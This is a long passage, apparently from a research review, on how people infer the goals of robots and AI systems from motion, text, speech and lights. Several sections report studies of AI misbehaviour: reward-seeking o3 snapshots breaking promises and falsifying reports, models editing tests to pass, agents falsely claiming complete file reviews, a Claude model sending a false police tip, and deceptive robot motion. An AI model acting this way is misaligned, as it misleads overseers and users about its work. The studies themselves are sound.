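All these planners depend on a guess about what the observer expects, and the results for HERB show how easily that guess can be wrong. The path meant to be predictable was a straight reach, but viewers did not find it more predictable than the bent one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and all five gave different reasons for different paths. One thought HERB's hand was big enough to knock over the other object on a direct path. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A single cost formula cannot match all of these expectations.

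One response is to learn the observer's expectations from data. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose collecting examples of how people would carry out a task, fitting a probability distribution to them, and then adjusting it according to how often people interrupt the robot:

P(path) ∝ P(path in demonstrations) × P(no interruption | path)

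Suppose two paths are equally common in the demonstrations, but people interrupt 10% of the robot's attempts at the first and 40% of its attempts at the second. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the estimate becomes 60% for the first path and 40% for the second.

Both kinds of data have problems. People may demonstrate a straight reach and still expect a machine with large hands to move differently. Wang and colleagues found that people's readiness to interrupt a robot depends on how competent it has been, so they may let it continue along a path they didn't expect. Pagliarani and colleagues call their estimates proxies and recommend checking them against how surprised people are and how well they anticipate the robot. They have not yet tested the method.

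There is little evidence on learned observers. In Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison, the score that used people's guesses best matched other people's guesses, which suggests that human data can capture things the formulas leave out, such as the viewing angle. But that score was based on almost the same thing it had to predict. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues describe a later system from Wallkotter's group that learned from examples labelled by existing legibility measures. Its developers evaluated it by its scores, not with a user study. A system trained this way can learn the errors of the formulas that labelled its data.

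People can instead learn how the robot moves. In early results from Dragan and Srinivasa, familiarity made a robot's movements more predictable, but only somewhat, and least when the movements were unnatural.

### Movements that mislead

A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the true goal can also lower it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception, and Shi and colleagues note that deliberate ambiguity could be useful against an opponent.

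In the example with two cups, hiding the goal lengthens the path less than revealing it does. If the hand first moves one unit straight ahead, between the cups, the observer still considers both equally likely, and the path to the right cup is only 5% longer than the straight line. Moving one unit to the left first misleads her into giving the left cup a probability of 0.77, but makes the path to the right cup 33% longer than the straight line.

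A movement can mislead even if nobody planned it to. In the tea experiment, the planner that only avoided collisions had no model of the observer, yet one participant said that the robot had "tricked" her. An observer who sees only a bent path cannot tell whether the planner was designed to help her, designed to deceive her or designed without taking her into account. If she believed that a robot bends towards the wrong cup as often as the right one, she could not use the bend to predict which cup it would take.

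## Goals that people attribute to machines, rightly and wrongly

People look for goals in moving objects even when nobody has suggested any. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The researchers asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film in geometrical terms. Two saw birds, and the others mostly saw people, for instance two men fighting while a woman hid in a house.

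Heider and Simmel told 36 other viewers to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of people they were. Almost all described the large triangle as aggressive. This shows how closely viewers agree, but not that people see characters unprompted. A third group, of 44 viewers, watched the film backwards. Most still described people, though their stories varied much more.

Some of this agreement comes from the film. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cut-out shapes between frames, and they included a fight, a chase and an escape. The triangle had no aims, but viewers who saw it chasing the circle had recognised a chase that the film-makers put there.

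Later work has narrowed down which motions have this effect. Changes of speed or direction with no outside cause matter, and so does where a shape points. In displays by Tao Gao and colleagues, which Torabian and Grossman describe, arrows that moved at random seemed to hunt a target like wolves when they kept pointing at it. An onlooker could similarly think a robot is pursuing her because its front happens to face her.

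It is less clear how much reasoning these impressions take. People's ratings of how much two shapes interact change when the film is played backwards, which suggests that people follow a story over time. But Tianmin Shu and colleagues predicted such ratings accurately with a computer model that had no explicit representation of goals. Seeing that one thing is reacting to another may be easier than working out what the first is trying to do.

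### Explaining a robot by its mind or its mechanism

People know that a robot runs on motors and software, so they can easily explain its behaviour mechanically instead of by its wishes. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues tested which kind of explanation 106 people preferred. Participants saw short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story came with two sentences, such as "iCub was fascinated by tool use" and "iCub grasped the closest object", and participants moved a slider towards the one that fitted better. On a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), the average was about 41. People leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations overall, but preferred the mental explanation for some stories.

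The robot's behaviour can shift these answers. In 2022 Marchesi and colleagues reported three experiments in which 119 people watched short documentaries beside iCub. For some, the robot greeted them, made eye contact and reacted to the films with sounds and facial expressions. For others, it made no eye contact, talked about its calibration and responded with beeps and repetitive movements. Only people who had met the sociable version became more likely to attribute the robot's actions to a mind. The two versions differed in so many ways that the experiments can't show which differences mattered. None of the differences was evidence about what controlled the robot, which in the sociable version was a person operating it remotely.

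Other researchers have found less difference in how people judge robots and humans. In a study by Sam Thellman and colleagues (2017), participants gave very similar ratings of how intentional everyday actions were, whether a person or a humanoid robot performed them. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) asked people to explain behavior in their own words, and found the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, though in somewhat different proportions. The iCub questionnaire probably gave a different result because its slider always offers a mechanical explanation. People who have to think of an explanation themselves may use the kind they use every day.

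### Goal language without belief in a mind

Someone can use goals to predict what a machine will do without believing that it has a mind, as in Dennett's example of the chess computer. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the more recent example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who in 2016 had to predict the program AlphaGo's moves by treating it as a rational opponent. AlphaGo chose moves by estimating how likely they were to lead to a win, so "it is trying to win" described what controlled it quite well, but nothing in the program gave a reason to expect that it would be disappointed to lose.

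In 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he lost his job in the dispute that followed. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had conscious experiences. People who used it more attributed more conscious experience to it. Such surveys measure whether people believe a chatbot has a mind, but not which goals they think it has or whether those beliefs help them predict what it does. Controlled studies of which goals people attribute to chatbots and software agents seem to be much rarer.

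Describing a machine as having a goal can mislead even a person who does so only to predict its behaviour, because it also leads them to expect that the machine will find another way if its first is blocked. If a driver's usual route is closed, we expect her to find another, and Bridewell notes that we would expect the same of a robot that meets a door it cannot open. A pedestrian who thinks of a delivery robot as wanting to reach number 14 will expect it to go round a locked gate. If its software only follows a stored path, it may wait at the gate until someone comes to fetch it.

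### The agent that ran past the coin

A system that has learned its behaviour has no stored path to look up, so even its developers may have to infer its goal from what it does. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this inference can go wrong in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level, jumped over obstacles and enemies, and earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end.

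A game-playing agent learned a different goal from the one it appeared to have. To people watching, it seemed to be after the coin, but when researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped and dodged competently, so its training had not simply stopped working.

Watching the agent longer during training would not have revealed this. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the coin and the end of the level are equally likely goals. An agent with either goal would run right in every training level, so after a hundred thousand levels she still gives each goal a probability of 0.50. Then she sees the agent run past a coin on a ledge off the direct route. If an agent seeking the coin would do this 5% of the time, and one seeking the end would do it 90% of the time, the probability that this agent is seeking the end rises to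 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

The remedy is to build situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Woodward did this for infants when she swapped the two toys. For the game, it might look like this:

| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end of the level | If the agent has only learned to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
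| Coin on a ledge partway along | Climbs to the coin | Runs past | Runs past |
| Coin on a ledge, end of the level on the left | Climbs to the coin | Runs left | Runs right |

Moving the coin rules out the first goal but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Distinguishing them would take a level like the one in the last row, which a tester would build only if she had thought of both possibilities. Developers can also vary the situation during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the resulting agents missed it less often.

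### Whose preferences a language model follows

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader that scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want looks the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research worked together on the test for it, and the full results are in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

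One could write in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore trained the model on thousands of documents they had generated, including news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if a made-up fact were true. In this study, a "belief" is a fact that the model has picked up this way and that can change what it does. The documents described what somebody rewards or prefers but never how AI models respond to it, so the model could not just copy the response.

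A single belief would not have been enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and it starts to write more of them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and taught another copy the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

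grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

The full experiment covered three matters of programming style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that the model had little reason to follow. Each matter required six pairs of parties and two directions per pair, for a total of 36 retrained copies of every model.

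To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had not fully learned the preference it was trained for, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it makes a single score hard to interpret, so a change in the score between two versions of the same model is better evidence.

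They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, all taken from one training run before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed relatively little, so the later snapshots had not just become more responsive to anything in the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

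A preference for loops is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

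| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who saw only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time would probably call it honest. The comparison shows that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

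Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests that checked their work. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

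The models sometimes stated the choice openly in their reasoning text, but reading that text would not have replaced the test. In separate experiments, two of the o3 snapshots reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%, so they took some of those actions without any such reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues point out several limits. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might have had unintended effects on the models, and a model that failed to recall the documents would appear not to care about the grader. Because the snapshots had no safety training, the figures do not show how the released o3 behaves.

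The test also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. Telling them apart would require testing the model in further situations where they lead to different actions.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

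*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a general measure of how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some allowance for error, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a robot chooses between two cups ten times and takes the right one nine times. The best prediction based on the goal "right cup" gives that cup a probability of 0.9 each time. The average natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choices is then −0.325, compared with −0.693 for random choice, so the robot scores the difference, 0.368. It would score 0 if it took each cup five times, and 0.693 if it always took the right one.

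The score depends on the goal that the tester proposes. In the training levels of the coin game, the agent would score equally well for seeking the coin and for seeking the end of the level. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) give a definition closer to a contrastive test, in which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

A goal can also change after an observer has identified it correctly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues study how far software agents depart from their original objective when they work for long periods without supervision, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They note that the change can be gradual and show only in subtle changes of behaviour, so a person who checks the agent's first few steps may be wrong about its goal later on.

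### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the sender claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The claim was false, and the page gave no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

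If a person had sent this message, we would naturally infer that he wanted to mislead the police and hide his identity. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) similarly describes the model as posing as a person who might have information. This is a fair description of the message, but readers could easily go on to infer that the model's goal was to deceive investigators.

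Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to the investigation, the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The ban on personal data may also explain the empty fields. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but said this view might change with further analysis.

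Bridewell draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If someone reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee, they meant to reach for the book but not to spill the coffee. Similarly, the model may have aimed to complete an example task without aiming to deceive the police.

The task makes that reading more likely but does not prove it, because a model that did aim to deceive could have sent the same message. A contrastive test would use copies of other pages, such as a bakery's order form or a library survey. If the model invented content for those just as readily, the testers would have little reason to think that the police mattered to its choice. They could also vary how clear it was that the form went to real people.

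Anthropic used this kind of check on separate security incidents, in which Claude had treated real systems as part of an exercise. The researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This counts against the idea that the model acted only because it thought the setting was a simulation.

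The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable, and the model's goal was not their main concern. A false tip can waste investigators' time whatever produced it, although the website's system had marked this one as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Outsiders could see only the message, so they had to rely on the company's account of the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

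## The channels compared, combined and in conflict

Ranking the channels from separate studies is hard because the studies use different tasks. People reading an explanation may have to predict a model's next answer, while people watching a robot arm may have to say which cup it will take. In a fairer comparison, researchers convey the same message through several channels and ask the same question each time.

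### One robot, four channels

Cohen and colleagues compared signals by filming their four-legged robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. In each situation, the robot took the same path and only the signal changed. The text and the voice used the same phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT". Each of 210 people watched ten of the 78 clips and predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six answers.

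Accuracy was about 14% without a signal, 44% with body movement, 58% with lights, 82% with voice and 88% with text. Random guessing among six answers would be right about 17% of the time, so people without a signal did no better than chance. Body movement slightly lowered people's confidence, while text and voice raised it above 5.5 out of 7. Trust ranged from about 4.5 without a signal to just over 5 with text or voice, but the differences were not significant.

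The design favoured text in several ways. Someone who read "TURNING LEFT" only had to find "Turn Left" in the list of answers, whereas someone who saw a crouch had to work out that the robot was giving way. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and viewers faced no glare or traffic. The body movements did not come from a planner that optimises legibility. A fairer test could ask people to step out of the robot's way instead of choosing a label. Text would probably still beat a lean, but its lead of 44 percentage points could shrink a good deal.

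### Lights against a talking humanoid

Schreiter and colleagues compared their robot's LED strip with the small talking humanoid mounted on top of the robot. The table shows how often people chose the answer the researchers counted as correct, with the online and museum results pooled.

| Message | LED strip | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Fault | 77% | 91% |
| Left turn | 33% | 77% |
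| Blocked path | 77% | 54% with speech, 28% without |

The scoring may explain why the lights seemed to do better than the humanoid on the last message. The humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it. The list of answers did not include a blocked path, and the researchers counted "communicated that an error occurred" as correct. A person who understood the request could reasonably have answered that the robot "tried to get attention", which counted as wrong. The red light also signalled faults, so it led people to the expected answer.

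Removing the humanoid's speech roughly halved its score on this message. The researchers did not separate speech from gesture for the other messages, so it is unclear how much of the humanoid's lead came from its voice.

Correct readings fell most for the lights between the online videos and the museum, except for the steady green pulse for an idle robot, which people read about equally well in both settings. Online viewers could replay each clip, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, so distraction and poor viewing angles may not be the only causes. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The paper gives the humanoid an average score of 55%, but the first three results in the table and the 54% for a blocked path would bring the average to 61% even if nobody had recognised the idle signal.

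These results are relevant to Cohen and colleagues' ranking, because one might expect video to make speech seem more effective than it is. In the museum, the package that included speech held up better than the lights. But the researchers had screened off the area to reduce distractions, so it was quieter than a street.

### When a second signal helps

Cohen and colleagues also combined signals, for example by showing a light on the left while the robot turned its body left. Matching signals did not make people more accurate than a single explicit signal. But confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed.

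In another experiment, a second cue did help. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, had 28 people predict where a humanoid robot would touch a screen by touching the spot themselves. The robot looked at the target, moved its arm toward it, or did both, and the arm stopped after 60% or 80% of its path. Gaze alone led to smaller errors than an arm that stopped at 60%, but larger errors than one that stopped at 80%. Gaze and arm together led to smaller errors than either alone at both distances. Everyone did the gaze-only trials first, so practice may explain part of the advantage over gaze. Practice is less likely to explain the advantage over the arm alone, because the researchers varied the order of the other trials.

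Bayes' rule suggests why the two studies differ. Suppose a pedestrian thinks a robot is equally likely to turn left or right. The word "left" on its screen is nine times as likely before a left turn as before a right turn, and a lean to the left is twice as likely. If errors in the two signals are independent, she can multiply these ratios to get the odds of a left turn.

| What she sees | Odds of a left turn | Probability |
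|---|---|---|
| A lean to the left | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| A lean and a glance to the left, equally informative | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The word "left" | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| The word "left" and a lean to the left | 18 to 1 | 0.95 |
| The word "left" and a lean to the right | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |

Gaze and an unfinished reach are both weak cues, so adding a second one to the first gains 13 percentage points. Adding a lean to the text "TURNING LEFT" gains only 5, because a viewer who has read the text already knows most of what the lean would show.

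The multiplication gives too high a figure if both signals come from the same source. Software that computes the text and the lean from one plan will get both wrong if the plan is wrong. The second signal still helps a pedestrian who misses or misreads the first, but it does not make the plan more likely to be right. Viewers who feel more confident because two signals agree may be overlooking this.

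### When signals disagree

In other clips, Cohen and colleagues showed conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Confidence was lower than with matching signals, and it fell more when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted. Confidence was still no lower than with no signal, and trust fell only slightly. The paper does not report which signal people followed.

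Several experiments have measured how conflict slows people down. *Theory of mind*, a review of research on how people understand other minds, describes one by Staudte and Crocker. A robot on video made statements such as "the sphere is next to a pyramid" and shifted its gaze about a second before naming each object. People confirmed the statements faster when the robot looked at the object it was about to name. *Speech and gaze conflicts in collaborative human-robot interactions* also found that matching speech and gaze helped people respond to a robot that told them which object to pick.

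In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) gave an industrial robot arm either drawn eyes or arrows that indicated where it would move. When the eyes were reliable, people looked at the target sooner and predicted it faster. When either cue then indicated the wrong place, people were slower to look at the right place and to answer. This slowdown was temporary, and a second study replicated the results.

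A pedestrian who believes a car's wrong signal can be hit. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people cross a virtual road 50 times in a room-sized simulator. Some cars had a bright band of light, and they told participants that it meant the car was yielding. During the first 36 crossings, the light came on 18 times, and the car stopped each time. On the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going at 30 miles per hour.

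Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Most had walked to the kerb and paused, and some set off as soon as the light came on. A few noticed that the car was not slowing and stepped back. The others apparently relied more on the car's movement. Trust fell to around 2 out of 10 on that crossing and largely recovered on the next.

The light failed again on the last crossing. This time, none of the 28 people who normally saw it come on a second before the car braked stepped out, but 5 of the 25 who normally saw it a second after braking began did. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous. They suggest that people who had an early light learned to wait and check that the car was braking, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

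The people who stepped out had some reason to trust a light that had been right all 18 times. But waiting a second to see whether the car slows is a tiny inconvenience compared with stepping in front of one that doesn't stop. The simulator may also have made people bolder than they would be on a real road. The researchers excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that did not stop.

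Sometimes the movement is ambiguous too. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (2024), Lee, Sidorov and colleagues put 30 people in a virtual street where an approaching car slowed either to let them cross or to join a queue at a red light. In both cases the car might flash its headlights, a familiar signal for giving way in Britain, or show an unfamiliar pulsing light band. The table shows how often people crossed while the car was still 6 to 39 metres away and its reason for slowing was unclear.

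| Signal | Car was yielding | Car was stopping for the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

People could partly tell from the car's movement whether it was yielding, since it braked harder when it was. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both cases, but the unfamiliar band made little difference. They became more cautious during the experiment. People therefore seem to weigh a signal by how well they know it and how often it has been right, which is close to the result of the calculation with odds, though some adjust only after a dangerous mistake.

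### What models say they value and what they choose

If a car's light signals that it will stop and the car keeps going, a pedestrian can see the contradiction within seconds. A language model's contradictions can go unnoticed, because it may state a principle in one conversation and break it in another without anyone comparing the two. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. Researchers now apply this distinction to language models.

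Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, first asked models about general principles, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In a separate conversation, they gave the model a sentence about a nurse or an engineer and made it choose "she" or "he". They measured the gap as

deviation = |rate of following the principle in concrete cases − rate of endorsing it in general|

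If a model endorses a principle in all ten wordings of the question but follows it in six of ten concrete cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation across the researchers' 23 questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some deviations are not contradictions, because the concrete question differs from the general one. In one case, the general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the concrete version has the model choose a partner itself. A model could answer that people care most about looks and still choose the richer partner without contradicting itself. In another, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the concrete cases involves sacrificing two. The average therefore includes both broken principles and reasonable answers to different questions.

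The measured gap also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by having 24 models compare them in the abstract. They inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two.

The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when it had to pick a value in every comparison, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. The model apparently had firm preferences about some pairs of values but none about others, so forcing it to choose added noise. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and their few remaining choices gave correlations near zero or negative.

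A low correlation is weak evidence that a model misrepresents its values, because the model may not have a settled ranking of them. The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

### What agents say they will do and did

In both of those studies, the model's choice was still only an answer to a written scenario. Software agents edit files and run commands, and the software around them logs what they do, so people can check an agent's statements against its actions.

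An agent's promise to follow its rules may not help predict whether it will. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), another model scored each agent's stated commitment to compliance from 1 to 5, and every agent scored at least 4 in every run. Under pressure, the agents then broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Their promises were too similar to show which runs these would be. Asking about a specific rule might have produced more informative answers, but the researchers did not test this.

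Words and actions can also conflict within a single reply. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that can operate software tools. In 8.57% of cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

The most thorough comparison concerns what agents say after they finish a task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws, and to report how they had done it. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helper agents.

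By this lenient standard, the agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed in its final report that the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it disclosed the gap. The models misled in different ways. Claude Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in 2%, while Grok 4.6 claimed a complete review in 10% and failed to mention the gap in 66%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

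This measure doesn't require judging whether an agent meant to deceive. It also differs from testing whether an explanation is faithful, because the log shows which files the agent read, but no comparable record shows why it gave an answer.

Reports from everyday work are less controlled but show similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined a set of users' complaints about agents and found that 10.3% were about agents misdescribing their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had updated only 14 of 15 files, although it had reported updating them all. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database's set-up, although its code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

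Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions. An agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. That alone is no fault, since a summary should be short, but they also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned. Their measure is

drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share that fits the log

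Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, but reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps fit the plan, but only two fit the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, but the more the work departed from the plan, the closer the reports were to the plan relative to the log. The measure compares only broad types of action, so it does not prove that any particular claim is false.

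The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Smyth and colleagues also used a model to classify reports, but their method was safer because they gave the model a list of unread files that ordinary software had compiled from the log.

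### Which of the two people believe

There seems to be no published experiment in which people see a language model say one thing and do another, then report which they believe. The closest evidence about machines comes from the car experiments, in which about a third of people followed a light that the car's movement contradicted. The analogy is loose because those people had to decide within seconds.

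Research on human promises suggests that people may give words too much weight. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) summarises a study by Chen and Houser in which observers could tell a promise from empty talk. But they overestimated how often people keep promises and could not reliably predict which ones would be kept.

What people say about an AI system can also differ from how they act on its advice. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A researcher who only asked whether they trusted it would have underestimated how much they relied on it. Participants were also unsure whether the assistant's false claims came from malicious instructions or honest mistakes.

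People may believe what a software agent says simply because they do not look at what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described checking agents' work with spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. They also cite a study of an interface designed to help people find errors in agents' logs, which raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by giving people an agent's report and log that disagree about whether it read a certain file, varying how easy the log is to read, and asking whether they would rely on the agent's review.

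### The four channels side by side

Only some of the differences between the channels have been measured by direct comparison. Cohen and colleagues compared all four, but tested only how accurately people read a robot's next move. Schreiter and colleagues compared lights with a combination of speech and gesture. The other figures in the table come from separate tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the channels. The second, third and fourth columns are inferences from how the systems work and from studies of single channels. Experiments have demonstrated each failure but have not shown how common it is in everyday use.

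| Channel | What state it can carry | What ties it to that state | What the reader must know | Typical failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Goals, plans, reasons, past actions, confidence as a number | In a simple robot, a fixed rule. In a language model, only what training happens to produce | The language, and what the system could know about itself | A fluent account that omits the cause or claims work not done | 88% correct in Cohen and colleagues. Misleading reports in 80% of incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues |
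| Speech | The same as text, and possibly confidence through tone | For the words, the same as text. For the tone, often just the voice settings and training recordings | The language, and whether the tone means anything | A confident tone whatever the probability, or words lost in noise | 82% correct in Cohen and colleagues. No reliable effect of tone on decisions in Stokes and colleagues |
| Image | Paths and positions, predicted scenes, a few states coded as lights | A drawing computed from the plan, or a code chosen by a designer. A self-portrait, like the sad comics, may have no tie | Little for a projected path, the code for a light | An unfamiliar code, or a convincing picture unrelated to the state | 58% correct for lights in Cohen and colleagues. 76% with a headset and 60% without a picture in Rosen and colleagues |
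| Action | The current goal, the next step, sometimes a hidden obstacle | The commands that carry out the plan also produce the movement | The possible goals, and what an efficient movement would look like | Several goals fit the same movement | 44% correct in Cohen and colleagues. Goals recognised 33% sooner with legible movement in Dragan and colleagues |
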